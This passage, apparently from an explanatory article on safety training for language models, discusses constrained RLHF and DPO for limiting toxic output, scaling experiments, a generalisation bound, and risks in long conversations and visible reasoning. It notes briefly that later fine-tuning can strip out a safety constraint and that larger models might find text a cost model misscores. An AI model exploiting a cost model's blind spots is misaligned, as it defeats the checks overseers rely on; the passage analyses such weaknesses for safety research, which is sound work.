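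$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} .$$

If the reference model is three times as likely to produce the first insult as the second, the ideal constrained policy is too, even if both have become rare. To stay optimal, the policy must therefore retain the reference model's information about which insults suit which prompts.

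Real training stops before the optimum, and PPO learns from the model's own samples instead of the fixed set of pairs DPO uses, so PPO may change the network differently. A fair test would train one copy of a model with DPO and another with a cost constraint until both were equally toxic, then fine-tune each on the same ten examples. Whatever the result, the constraint applies only during the original training, so someone who fine-tunes the model later can leave it out.

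### Larger models and longer conversations

Most of the toxicity experiments used GPT-2 or Pythia-70M, and Safe RLHF used Alpaca-7B. Liu and colleagues also tested risk-conditioned RLHF on Pythia-2.8B and on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is more than 100 times as large as Pythia-70M. They report that one adjustable model again performed about as well as separately trained ones.

Their main tests of generalisation varied the risk level rather than the kind of prompt. They prove that the shortfall at an untrained risk level is at most $\varepsilon + 2Lh$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest shortfall at the trained levels, $h$ is the widest gap between neighbouring levels, and $L$ is a constant that depends on how quickly performance changes with the risk level. Training at more closely spaced levels therefore tightens the guarantee. No similar argument works for prompts, because a new prompt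 doesn't lie between two old ones in any obvious way.

Even 8 billion parameters is small compared with the 175 billion in GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Developers of today's leading chat models rarely publish their sizes. A larger model may be better at recognising a provoking prompt, but it may also be better at finding text that the cost model scores wrongly. The ranking of methods can also change with size, as it did for constrained GRPO and PPO in Girgis and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

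Evidence from deployed models doesn't show whether a constraint would keep toxicity low in a large one. Neither OpenAI's rule-based rewards nor its safe-completion training sets a threshold on a separate cost, and the results OpenAI reports for both methods concern safety in general rather than toxicity specifically.

Long conversations give a model more chances to produce toxic text. If each response had an independent 0.5% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic response over 20 turns would be $1 - 0.995^{20}$, or about 9.5%. The responses are unlikely to be independent, because each one becomes part of the next prompt. Models produce more toxic text after toxic prompts than after innocuous ones, so one insult could lead to more. Safe RLHF's limit applied to single answers, so it didn't cover the total over a conversation or this kind of escalation.

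Models that write out their reasoning before answering raise a similar problem. If the cost model scores only the final answer, the limit doesn't apply to the reasoning, which some products show to users. If it scores the reasoning too, it may penalise a model for naming a slur while working out why not to use it.
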